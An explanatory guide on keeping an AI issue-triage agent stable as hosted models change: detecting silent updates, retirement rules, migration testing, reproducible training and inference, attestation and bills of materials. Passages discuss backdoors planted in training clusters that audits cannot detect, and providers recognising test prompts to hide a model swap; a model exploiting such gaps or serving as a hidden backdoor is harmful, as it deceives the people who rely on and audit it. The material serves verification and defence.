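At the ordinary temperature of 1, the team would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the update reliably. At a very low temperature, a prompt whose top two tokens were equally likely before the update gives the same answer nearly every time after it, while a prompt with one clearly most likely token shows no change. The paper proves the general result that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and vanishes otherwise.

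Exact ties are common in practice because computers round the scores and because other requests in the batch change them slightly, though in theory ties should almost never occur. B3IT finds ties by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that receive more than one answer. It then sends each of these 50 times to record how often each answer appears. For later checks, it sends five of these prompts three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved.

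A single prompt would give too many false alarms. If A and B are still tied, three answers will all match a quarter of the time, as three coin tosses would. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

On nine open-weight models with known changes, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, the best of the older methods that use only output, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

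The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. At that pace, each endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The rates are hard to compare because the studies used different detection rules and the later one chose mainly cheap endpoints, whose operators may have more reason to save on hardware.

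One of the eight changes has a public explanation. Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, recorded in its changelog that it redirected `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters, on January 29, 2026. A team that used the old name, with its full version number, would have kept getting answers, with no error. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer one around the same time, so the researchers suspect that the other two hosts did something similar.

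B3IT is also limited, because the researchers found border inputs on at most 78% of the 131 endpoints in a separate search. On two endpoints, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so they could not see the first token the model wrote. A more serious limit for current agents is that GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no log-probabilities. Log-probability tracking therefore can't work on it, and B3IT can't use the low temperature that makes it sensitive.

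### Could a provider hide a change?

A provider that wanted to conceal a change could watch for the test prompts and answer them with the old model or a stored reply. A single letter that arrives every hour is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues think this would probably create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

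Providers can also make testing harder without meaning to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there. The test still worked on OpenAI's own service.

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that testers vary their accounts and network addresses and make their questions look like normal use. They also recommend publishing one set of questions so that others can repeat the test, and keeping a second set private and replacing it regularly. If the answers to the private questions change but the answers to the public ones don't, the provider has probably adapted the model to the test. Only a cryptographic proof of which model ran could rule this out completely.

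For the triage team, an accident or a routine update is much more likely than a deception. The team can use its own past issues as test questions, since they look just like the agent's normal work and test what the team cares about. Suppose it runs 200 old issues through the agent every week in a separate test repository, and the agent normally labels 95% of them correctly. A drop to 85% would stand out, but a drop to 93% would not, because chance alone often causes a difference of that size. This test is far less sensitive than log-probability tracking, but it won't raise an alarm about a server update that doesn't change the labels.

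When the score drops, the team will want to know which model answered, so it should save the model name and request ID from every run. OpenAI's support staff can use the ID to trace a request. The `openai-version` header in each response gives the API version, which is currently `2020-10-01` for every model, so it can't be used to identify the model.

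## What happens when a pinned model is withdrawn?

A team can keep using a pinned package after its author deletes it if the team saved a copy, but it can't save a copy of a hosted model, because the provider sends only the model's answers. When the provider stops serving the pinned snapshot, the triage agent either fails or gets a different model.

Providers routinely retire models, usually one to two and a half years after release. They first deprecate a model, which means they announce its retirement but keep serving it, and later shut it down.

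### The retirement rules

The table covers language models. It counts a model's life from its release, or from the date in its name.

| Service | Notice | Life of recent models | Calls after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised models; previews may get only 2 weeks | 12 to 30 months | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 25 months, mostly under 17 | Fail with a 404 ("not found") error |
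| Google's Gemini API | Recently between none and 15 weeks | 8 weeks to 17 months | Failed until mid-2026, now often go to another model |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version is out; new users blocked a month before it | 12 to 16 months | Usually fail with a 404 error |

OpenAI reserves the right to give less than six months' notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, and it didn't explain why the notice was shorter. A scheduled job could read a model's shutdown date from the optional `shutdown_date` field and warn the triage team well ahead.

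Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. An alias can stop working when its snapshot is retired. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, both the dated name and the undated `claude-sonnet-4-5` stopped working.

#### Redirected names

Google now often redirects requests for old models to newer ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on August 13, 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. By October 8, Google was sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. That day it also announced that `gemini-3.5-flash`, another generally available model, now redirected to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

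Since December 1, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's prices, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's copy of Google's announcements. Google also warned of breaking changes, including settings the new model does not accept, so a redirected request may still fail.

A redirect suits a team that cares mostly about staying online. For a team that pinned the model on purpose, a redirect means the agent keeps running with the job's credentials on a model nobody on the team has tested. An error stops the triage agent, but the team finds out the same day.

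#### Dates that change

Published shutdown dates can be unreliable. Google had listed October 16, 2026, as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In July, users in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* got 404 errors, and one reported a "massive production outage" before service returned. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that on August 3 Google removed the shutdown date. On September 18 Google announced that the 2.5 models were not deprecated. On November 2 it deprecated 2.5 Flash, and on December 1 it began sending the model's requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

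Withdrawal dates also depend on where a team buys the model. On November 16, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed `gemini-3.7-flash` and `gemini-3.5-flash` as supported, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began redirecting requests for both. Amazon Bedrock also sets its own dates for Claude models.

#### Preserved weights

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models long-term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It also interviews models about their retirement and keeps the transcripts. After a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6, Anthropic published guidance for users who have to switch models.

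Under this commitment, Anthropic could bring a withdrawn model back, but it has set no date for doing so. Customers can't call a preserved model or download its weights, so the commitment doesn't keep their pipelines running. OpenAI comes closer to what an operator needs, since some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date.

### The shutdown of June 2026

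On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company then disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic can't verify its users' nationality at scale. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

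The department lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier under a separate approval.

No notice period applied here, and pinning made no difference. Anthropic now lists June 9, 2027, as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5, but that date covers only the company's own decisions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach to controlling AI models as volatile, so teams should allow for another withdrawal like this one.

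The order did not affect Anthropic's older models. A triage team using Fable 5 could have switched to an older model within hours if it had already tested that model. If the order had been wider, or if Anthropic's whole service had failed, the team would have needed a model from a different provider.

### What else is tuned to the model

Changing the model's name in a settings file takes a minute, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that other parts of the system may depend on the old model. Developers adjust their prompts to one model's behaviour, set thresholds to match its range of answers, and design filters around how it refuses requests. No file declares these dependencies, so no tool can warn that a new model breaks them.

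The triage agent might have three of them:

| Part | What it assumes | What a new model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for a label | The answer is a single word | Add an explanation, so the script finds no valid label |
| Rule that posts labels with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 | Such labels are right 95% of the time | State 0.9 for almost everything, so more wrong labels get through |
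| Filter that sends answers containing "I can't help" to a person | Refusals contain this phrase | Refuse in other words, so the agent posts the refusal as a comment |

The third failure might not appear for weeks, until somebody opens an issue that the new model refuses to handle.

Cesarano and Monperrus also explain why a user's lockfile can't solve the problem. Enforcing the version it records requires either a local copy or a neutral registry whose history nobody can rewrite. A hosted model usually has neither, because the provider holds the only copy and decides which version its name refers to. They propose contracts in which the provider agrees to versioning rules and ties each snapshot to a cryptographic record.

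The paper overstates the problem when it says that customers cannot select an earlier version. The study it cites, of GPT-4 and prime numbers, compared two versions that customers could choose by name. Dated snapshots give a team that choice for a year or more. But the paper is right that once a snapshot is withdrawn, the team can restore its old prompt and filters but not the model they were made for.

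A lockfile can't keep the model available, but a similar record can show what the team has to check when it changes. The triage team could commit a file like this one, with invented values:

```yaml
model: claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929
prompt: sha256-83fa...
confidence_threshold: 0.8
refusal_filter: sha256-1c07...
test_cases: sha256-e95b...
correct_labels: 95%
```

An automatic check could then reject any pull request that changes the model without also updating the test result.

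### What breaks in a move

Some failures are predictable because providers announce the changes that cause them. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, and the API version of October 21, 2026, removed the setting. A pipeline that set the temperature to 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail on its first request to the replacement.

Google changed more when it replaced its Antigravity agent on September 17, 2026. It renamed the agent's tool for creating files from `write_file` to `write_to_file` and changed the tool's arguments. The agent also now edits files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Developers who ran these tools on their own computers had 18 days to change their code before the old version shut down.

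Automation services are another place to check for withdrawn models. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users that any automation naming Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Each user had to find and edit the affected steps.

Changes in answer quality are harder to predict, and much of the public evidence is individual complaints. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer reports that only one preview model, since retired, could do a certain task reliably, and that Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated 90% of the time. The developer mentions thousands of logs, but the complaint covers one app with one prompt, which may have suited the old model unusually well. People whose migration went smoothly also have little reason to post.

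*Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* is more useful because it includes error logs. The developer's pipeline turned scanned pages into structured data and had three fallback models to try in turn. On June 18, 2026, two of them returned 404 errors because Google had shut them down on June 1. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was still available but cut its output off at about 5,900 tokens, when a page typically needed 10,000 or more.

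### Moving the triage agent

Suppose the triage agent uses `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic announced its retirement on September 30, 2026, and recommended `claude-sonnet-5-5` as the replacement. Users had 61 days to switch. The test results below are invented.

#### Recording test cases

The team starts with the 200 old issues it already uses for its weekly test. For each one, it saves the issue's text, the label a maintainer considers correct, and anything the agent must not do, such as closing the issue. It also adds some awkward cases, such as issues that are in other languages or quote malicious code.

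Both models should see the same documentation, but the real documentation has changed since the issues were opened, so the test needs a frozen copy and a search tool that runs on it. Saved search results aren't enough, because the new model may search for different words.

The team has to record the old model's answers before November 30, since the model can't produce any more after that. It should also keep the test cases in its own repository. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its service for running such tests and told customers to move to a separate tool called Promptfoo.

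#### Repeated runs and a threshold

Each model labels each issue five times. Before looking at the results, the team decides that the new model may be at most three percentage points less accurate. If the team chose the limit afterwards, it would be tempted to accept whatever result it got.

The old model gets 95% right and the new one 94%. For each issue, the team subtracts the old model's score from the new one's, and these differences have a standard deviation of 15 points. With *n* issues, the 95% margin of error is about

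1.96 × 15 / √*n*.

With 200 issues, the margin is 2.1 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 3.1 points worse to 1.1 points better. That range extends just past the limit, so the test is inconclusive. With 400 issues and the same scores, the margin falls to 1.5 points and the range is 2.5 points worse to 0.5 points better, which is within the limit. Running the same 200 issues more times would help less, because much of the uncertainty comes from which issues are in the sample.

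An average can also hide a serious change. Suppose 20 of the issues report security flaws, so each model produces 100 labels for them. The old model labels them "question" twice and the new one does so nine times. The team had set a limit of five, so the new model fails even though its overall score is fine. The team adds a sentence to the prompt explaining what counts as a security report, then tests the new prompt on security issues the team hasn't used before, because it might work only on the original 20.

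Testing is a poor safeguard against forbidden actions. Even if the agent closes no issues in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. It is safer to give the agent a tool that can add labels but can't close issues.

#### A trial on live issues

Old issues may not resemble new ones, so for two weeks both models process every incoming issue. The agent posts only the old model's label. The new model's tools record its requests without carrying them out, and a maintainer reviews the cases where the two models' outputs differ.

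The team runs the old model twice on the same issues to find out how much disagreement is normal. If the old model's two runs differ on 6% of the issues and the old and new models differ on 7%, the team has little to investigate.

The trial also shows the cost and speed of the new model. When Google announced that it would redirect Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, it warned that Carbon could use more tokens for reasoning, which raises the bill and the waiting time even though the price per token is the same. A job with a two-minute limit might then time out.

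#### A fallback

After the switch, the team can return to the old model until November 30. For emergencies after that, it needs a backup model, preferably from another provider, with its own prompt version and test results. The team should run the tests on the backup about once a month, so it doesn't find out during an outage that the model has been withdrawn or cuts its answers short.

If neither model is available, the triage agent's job can simply leave the issue unlabelled and notify a maintainer. A late label does little harm, so this is better than falling back on an untested model.

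### Running an open-weight model

A team can avoid provider retirements by downloading a model's weights. It can then hash the files, keep them as long as it likes and run the model on its own hardware. This is the local copy that Cesarano and Monperrus refer to.

An open-weight model can run on modest hardware. Willison (2026), for example, ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop in November. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 13.5 GB compressed to 4 bits. Compression can reduce accuracy, so the team has to test the compressed version and pin that exact file.

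The cost depends mainly on how busy the machine is. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 issues a month and uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens for each. At Gemini 4 Hydrogen's prices of $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, the monthly bill would be $37.50. A rented machine with a suitable graphics processor, at an assumed $1 an hour, would cost about $730 for a full month. The two would cost the same at about 19,500 issues a month, if one machine could handle that many. The team could save money by starting the machine once a day and labelling the new issues together.

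The team also has to maintain the software that runs the model. Because this software and the graphics driver can affect the model's answers, the team has to pin the whole setup, ideally in a container image referenced by hash, and keep that image secure. Model files can also be dangerous. In February 2024, researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

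Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company avoids this work, but the company can still withdraw the model. DigitalOcean, for example, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, and requests for the model return a 404 error after it is retired. The team could still move to another host or run the weights itself, but it would have to test the new setup.

For a small triage team, a hosted model with a tested replacement is probably the better choice, since it costs less and the team would need the same test cases either way. Open weights make more sense for work that must be repeatable years later, such as an audit. They can also be the fallback. The team would store the weights and container image, start a machine only when the hosted model is unavailable, and pay for a few hours of use instead of a whole month.

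## Can outsiders verify what an agent was built from and what ran?

A team that stores an open-weight model can hash the files to confirm they haven't changed. But the hash doesn't show which data the maker used for training, or whether somebody tampered with it. With a hosted model, the team also has to take the provider's word for which model answered.

Outsiders can rebuild ordinary software to check how it was made. They can rarely do this for a model, although a small one released in September 2026 allows it. They can more easily check which model produced an answer, as long as they have the weights.

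### How a second build exposes tampering

The attackers who made the malicious Trivy release in March 2026 changed the release workflow so that it fetched malicious source code during the build. Reading the scanner's code in the repository would not have revealed this. If Trivy's builds were reproducible, an outsider could have noticed it in three steps:

1. Download the scanner's source code for that version and set up the build environment the project specifies.
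2. Build the program.
3. Compare its hash with the hash of the official download.

If three strangers all get the hash `19d0...` and the official file's hash is `c7e4...`, something other than the published source probably went into the official file.

Outsiders can check a build by rebuilding it from the published source and comparing the results, but this works only if untampered builds always give the same result. The comparison also can't reveal malicious code in the published source, because every rebuild would contain it too.

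### Why training usually fails this check

Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. If an attacker breaks into a training cluster and gives a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger, nobody can detect it by repeating the training on clean machines and comparing file hashes. The hashes would differ even if nobody had tampered with the model.

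Much of the variation comes from rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums among thousands of cores, and different hardware divides them differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow over a long run.

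#### A training run that anyone can repeat

*OPEN-1B*, by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026), presents a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training outsiders can repeat bit for bit. Gensyn released the training data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far in calling training inherently non-reproducible.

Many machine-learning tools have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine. Gensyn needed the same result on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors, so it had to remove several differences between them:

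- **Additions** happen in one fixed order on all hardware.
- **Multiplying and then adding** always rounds twice, because some chips would otherwise round only once.
- **Numbers extremely close to zero** become zero everywhere, as they already do on Apple's GPUs.
- **Random numbers** depend only on a starting seed and a position, and not on how the hardware divides the work.
- **Training data** arrives in the same order however many GPUs there are.

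An outsider audits a step by repeating the work of all the GPUs, one after another, on a single computer and comparing the result with the published hash. The run used 400 billion tokens, or about 85,000 steps at its main batch size. Based on Gensyn's speed on eight H100 GPUs, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step and 2.4 years for the whole run, so the plan is for many auditors to share the work.

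Auditors would have to check nearly every step. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. If someone tampered with a single step, auditors who checked a random 1% of steps would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

Reproducibility also made training about five times slower than an optimised ordinary setup on the same 48 GPUs, not counting the time spent hashing the model after each step. With hashing, as in the actual run, it was nearly seven times slower. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained the model on far less data than comparable models, and it does worse on benchmarks.

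A complete audit would show that Gensyn used the published data and procedure. An outsider could then search the data for a backdoor, but the audit itself wouldn't reveal one. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, which the company describes as proprietary. Unless they can inspect that library, their audit rests partly on trust in Gensyn.

The slowdown from reproducibility may shrink. *CertiSum* (2026) describes training that stays identical across AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. But it uses a 4-bit number format, which itself saves time, so the comparison doesn't show how much reproducibility alone slows training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built deterministic operations into both training and inference (running the finished model) with "minimal performance overhead", partly to make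 debugging easier. An outsider who wanted to repeat the training would still need the data, which makers of open-weight models often keep private.

Outsiders can sometimes check part of a model's history. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating the repeatable steps, such as preparing data or compressing weights, from training. For example, if the triage team downloads a 4-bit version of an open-weight model, it could compress the original weights with the same tool and settings and compare hashes. A match would show that nobody altered the model during compression.

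### Why the same question gets different answers

Inference should be easier to repeat than training because the weights don't change, but a model at temperature 0 may still answer the same question differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes a test that sent an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

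The differences arise because the number of requests that the server processes together in a batch keeps changing. People often blame GPU cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this isn't the main cause, because a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data.

A kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute a complete sum for one request. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the rounding.

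Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size. For example, the kernel always splits a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Deterministic inference was slower. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the developers improved one kernel. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, added a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the mode's two faster versions and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

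#### Deterministic inference in 2026

On a busy service, the slowdown can affect everyone. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch onto slower kernels, cutting total output by 56%. The paper's alternative is to generate tokens at full speed, check them, and redo any that don't match. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead of this method is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need deterministic answers.

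Later systems are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast kernels but controls their batch sizes. It produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference. *Detent* (2026) instead makes the choice of kernel independent of the batch and runs at nearly normal speed.

But a deterministic mode may not cover everything that varies. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested SGLang and its main competitor, vLLM. It varied the batch, how the server divided a long prompt into chunks, and whether the server reused stored work from an earlier request. It then compared the model's complete raw scores for the next token, bit by bit. Most of the deterministic configurations gave identical scores every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. The table shows the Gemma results for configurations that use the same attention software.

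| Server and mode | Different batches | Different chunks | Reused work |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 70 of 296 match | 0 of 90 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, normal | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 10 of 14 |

A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the answer, and Qin and colleagues don't call these results bugs. Still, a team should test the deterministic mode with its own model before relying on it. Their own server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used a computer to prove that scheduling and stored work can't change its scores. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

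If the triage team ran its own model in a working deterministic mode with a fixed seed, the same issue would always get the same label, whether correct or not, as long as the prompt and every tool result were also identical.

### Checking an answer by running it again

Deterministic inference gives an auditor a simple way to check which model ran. The provider saves the input, output and settings of each request, and the auditor reruns some of the requests with the expected weights. If the outputs match exactly, that is strong evidence that the provider used those weights.

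If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, an auditor who repeats 100 randomly chosen requests has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The provider has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check, for instance by publishing a hash of its log. The statistical tests described earlier need no cooperation from the provider, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that one of them did no better than chance when a substitute model produced a fifth of the answers.

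An auditor can't check what ran by repeating a request unless the two setups match. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services hosting two open-weight models, always taking the most likely token, and ran the same models on their own computers. The services' answers never exactly matched the local ones. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results on ordinary software when the GPU model, software versions, compression format and division of the model among GPUs were the same. Batch size could still change the results, so the auditor would have to match that too.

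Integer arithmetic could remove the need for identical hardware, because adding integers in a different order gives the same total. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical output from a small Qwen model on an Apple processor and an AMD one.

*Detent* mentions EigenAI, a system that audits inference by running it again. With a closed model, only the provider and anyone it gives access to can rerun the inference. The triage team could not rerun Claude's inference itself, so it would have to trust an auditor or use other evidence.

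### Signed build records

A signed build record, or attestation, is a statement that a certain build system made a certain file from certain inputs. in-toto is a framework for signing a record of each step in a build, and the SLSA standard defines levels of assurance for such records. GitHub can create attestations for software built in its workflows, and npm and PyPI can display them for packages, so a typical open-source project needs little more than some setup to provide them.

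For the triage agent's command-line program, a record could look like this in outline, with invented values:

```yaml
file: agent-cli-1.4.2
hash: sha256-2f60...
built_from: example/agent-cli, commit 9c1e07...
built_by: GitHub Actions, release.yml
```

The team can check that the file came from the expected repository and workflow, but it still has to trust the code in that repository and the system that built and signed the file.

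The attackers who compromised LiteLLM uploaded their versions with stolen publishing credentials. Installers would have rejected those uploads if they had required an attestation from LiteLLM's usual release workflow and the uploads lacked one. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this case as a compromised pipeline that could produce valid signatures for malicious code, but that description fits the attack on Trivy better. In that attack, an attestation could have correctly named the project and its altered workflow even though the file contained malicious code. A reproducible build could have exposed the tampering.

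An attacker who controls a training cluster can also get a valid record for a backdoored model, and an outsider usually can't repeat the training to check it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, SLSA and in-toto relocate the gap instead of closing it, because people then have to trust whoever signs the record.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's other software can't read or change. It can provide evidence of which model answered a request:

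1. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software and model weights that it loads.
2. The hardware signs a report that contains this hash and a key for checking the server's signatures.
3. The server signs each answer.
4. The user checks both signatures and compares the hash in the report with the expected one.

Ristea and Mavroudis compare the report to a content hash, because any change to the measured configuration produces a different report. A hosted model could then have something close to a real pin, and the triage agent could refuse answers from an unapproved configuration.

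That would also create work. OpenAI's fingerprint for one dated GPT-4o snapshot took 129 values in two months. If each value reflected a change that the report covered, the team would have had to approve a new configuration about twice a day. In practice, the team would probably delegate these approvals to the provider or an auditor, or the report would have to list the weights and the serving software separately.

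Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first token rose by 16%. With a single request, output fell by 15%. These figures don't establish the slowdown for a much larger model spread over many GPUs.

Users still have to trust the hardware maker, which is a serious assumption because the provider has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated the TEE.fail attack, which let someone with physical access extract the keys that protected servers use to sign attestation reports. With a closed model, users also need somebody to confirm which hash belongs to which model. The attestation report would show that the configuration stayed the same, but not how the provider trained the model.

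Apple uses a related design in Private Cloud Compute, which runs larger models for iPhones and Macs. The device checks the server's software before sending any data. For commercial model APIs in general, the main obstacle is adoption. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the necessary key-management system does not yet exist at commercial scale.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing all of its data. A provider could publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which binds it to those weights without revealing them, and then prove that an answer came from them. The user would not have to trust the provider's hardware or see the model.

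The user would still have to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. Like a file hash, the commitment identifies the weights but not the data used to train them. A provider could therefore give a valid proof that an answer came from a backdoored model.

The method is still slow for large models. In 2024, zkLLM, one of the systems Cai and colleagues cite, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. This would be impractical for a triage agent that makes several model calls per issue, even though nobody is waiting for the label. Ristea and Mavroudis describe such proofs as a subject of active research rather than a commercial product.

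### What a bill of materials can record

Each of these methods checks one claim, such as which source code a file came from. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists everything but doesn't prove that the entries are right. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both cover AI. SPDX 3.0, published in 2024, can describe how a developer trained a model, its known limitations and its energy use. It can also record a dataset's size, collection method and known biases, and link a model to the data used to train or test it. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023. Each model component can include a model card, a structured description of the model's design, data, test results and intended use.

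Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 has a dedicated type for prompts, but a team can list a prompt as an ordinary file with a hash. Part of the triage agent's SBOM might look like this in simplified CycloneDX, written in YAML instead of the real JSON to allow comments. All values except the model's name are invented.

```yaml
components:
  - type: application
    name: agent-cli
    version: 1.4.2
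    hash: sha256-2f60...
  - type: file
    name: triage-prompt.md
    hash: sha256-83fa...
  - type: machine-learning-model
    name: claude-sonnet-5-5
    hash:            # CANNOT FILL: the team has no copy
    architecture:    # CANNOT FILL: not public in full
    datasets:        # CANNOT FILL: not public in full
    ancestors:       # CANNOT FILL: not public in full
services:
  - name: documentation-search
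    provider: Example Docs
    version: 3.2     # reported by the server, not verified
    dependencies:    # CANNOT FILL: known only to the operator
```

The team can complete the entries for the files it has. For the model and the hosted server, it has little more than a name and whatever the operators publish. It should mark these gaps as unknown, because a reader could take an empty list of datasets to mean that no datasets were used.

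An SBOM also has to match the run it describes. If the triage agent's local MCP server starts from "latest", an SBOM generated on Monday may be wrong on Tuesday. The team can either pin the server or generate a new SBOM during each run.

#### Guidance and legal duties

CISA's 2026 minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) are non-binding guidance. They add a requirement for a hash of each component, which the triage team can't meet for a hosted model. In 2025, the G7 cybersecurity working group published a shared vision of SBOMs for AI, which supports extending SBOMs beyond ordinary software.

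The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes the clearest legal duty to produce an SBOM. From December 2027, manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU must prepare a machine-readable SBOM covering at least the top-level dependencies, though they don't have to publish it. A triage agent used only in a team's own repository would normally not count as a product on the market, but a company that sold the agent as software could have this duty.

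AI laws mostly require other kinds of records, and mostly from model developers. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the EU's AI Act requires model providers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires them to disclose and justify substantial modifications. Neither requirement gives the triage team a hash or a full list of training data for its SBOM.

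### Can a list follow a model's ancestry?

Even the ordinary software around a model has a long list of components. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative AI system from 48 open-source projects, covering data collection, training, inference and shared infrastructure. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies and brought in 11,508 packages transitively. The total was about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines from transitive packages for every line in the projects themselves.

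The count omits links that appear only at run time, such as graphics drivers, and the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++. But few teams run all 48 projects. The triage team uses a hosted model, so the model's provider handles most of this software, and the team can't see which packages the provider uses.

Package managers can automatically list a program's dependencies, but no comparable tool exists for a model's ancestors. A developer may train a model on another model's answers or average the weights of several models. Someone else may then compress the result and publish it under nearly the same name. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent this history because they assume repeatable steps with a single parent. They also note that model cards and proposed AI bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them across organisations.

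A build record can list many inputs, as it must for ordinary software, and both SPDX and CycloneDX can name several ancestors, so the point about single parents is exaggerated. Getting correct information for those fields is harder. Developers may not know a model's full history, or may keep it private because of trade secrets, data licences or possible lawsuits. Even if someone names a parent model, an outsider usually can't repeat the training to confirm it.

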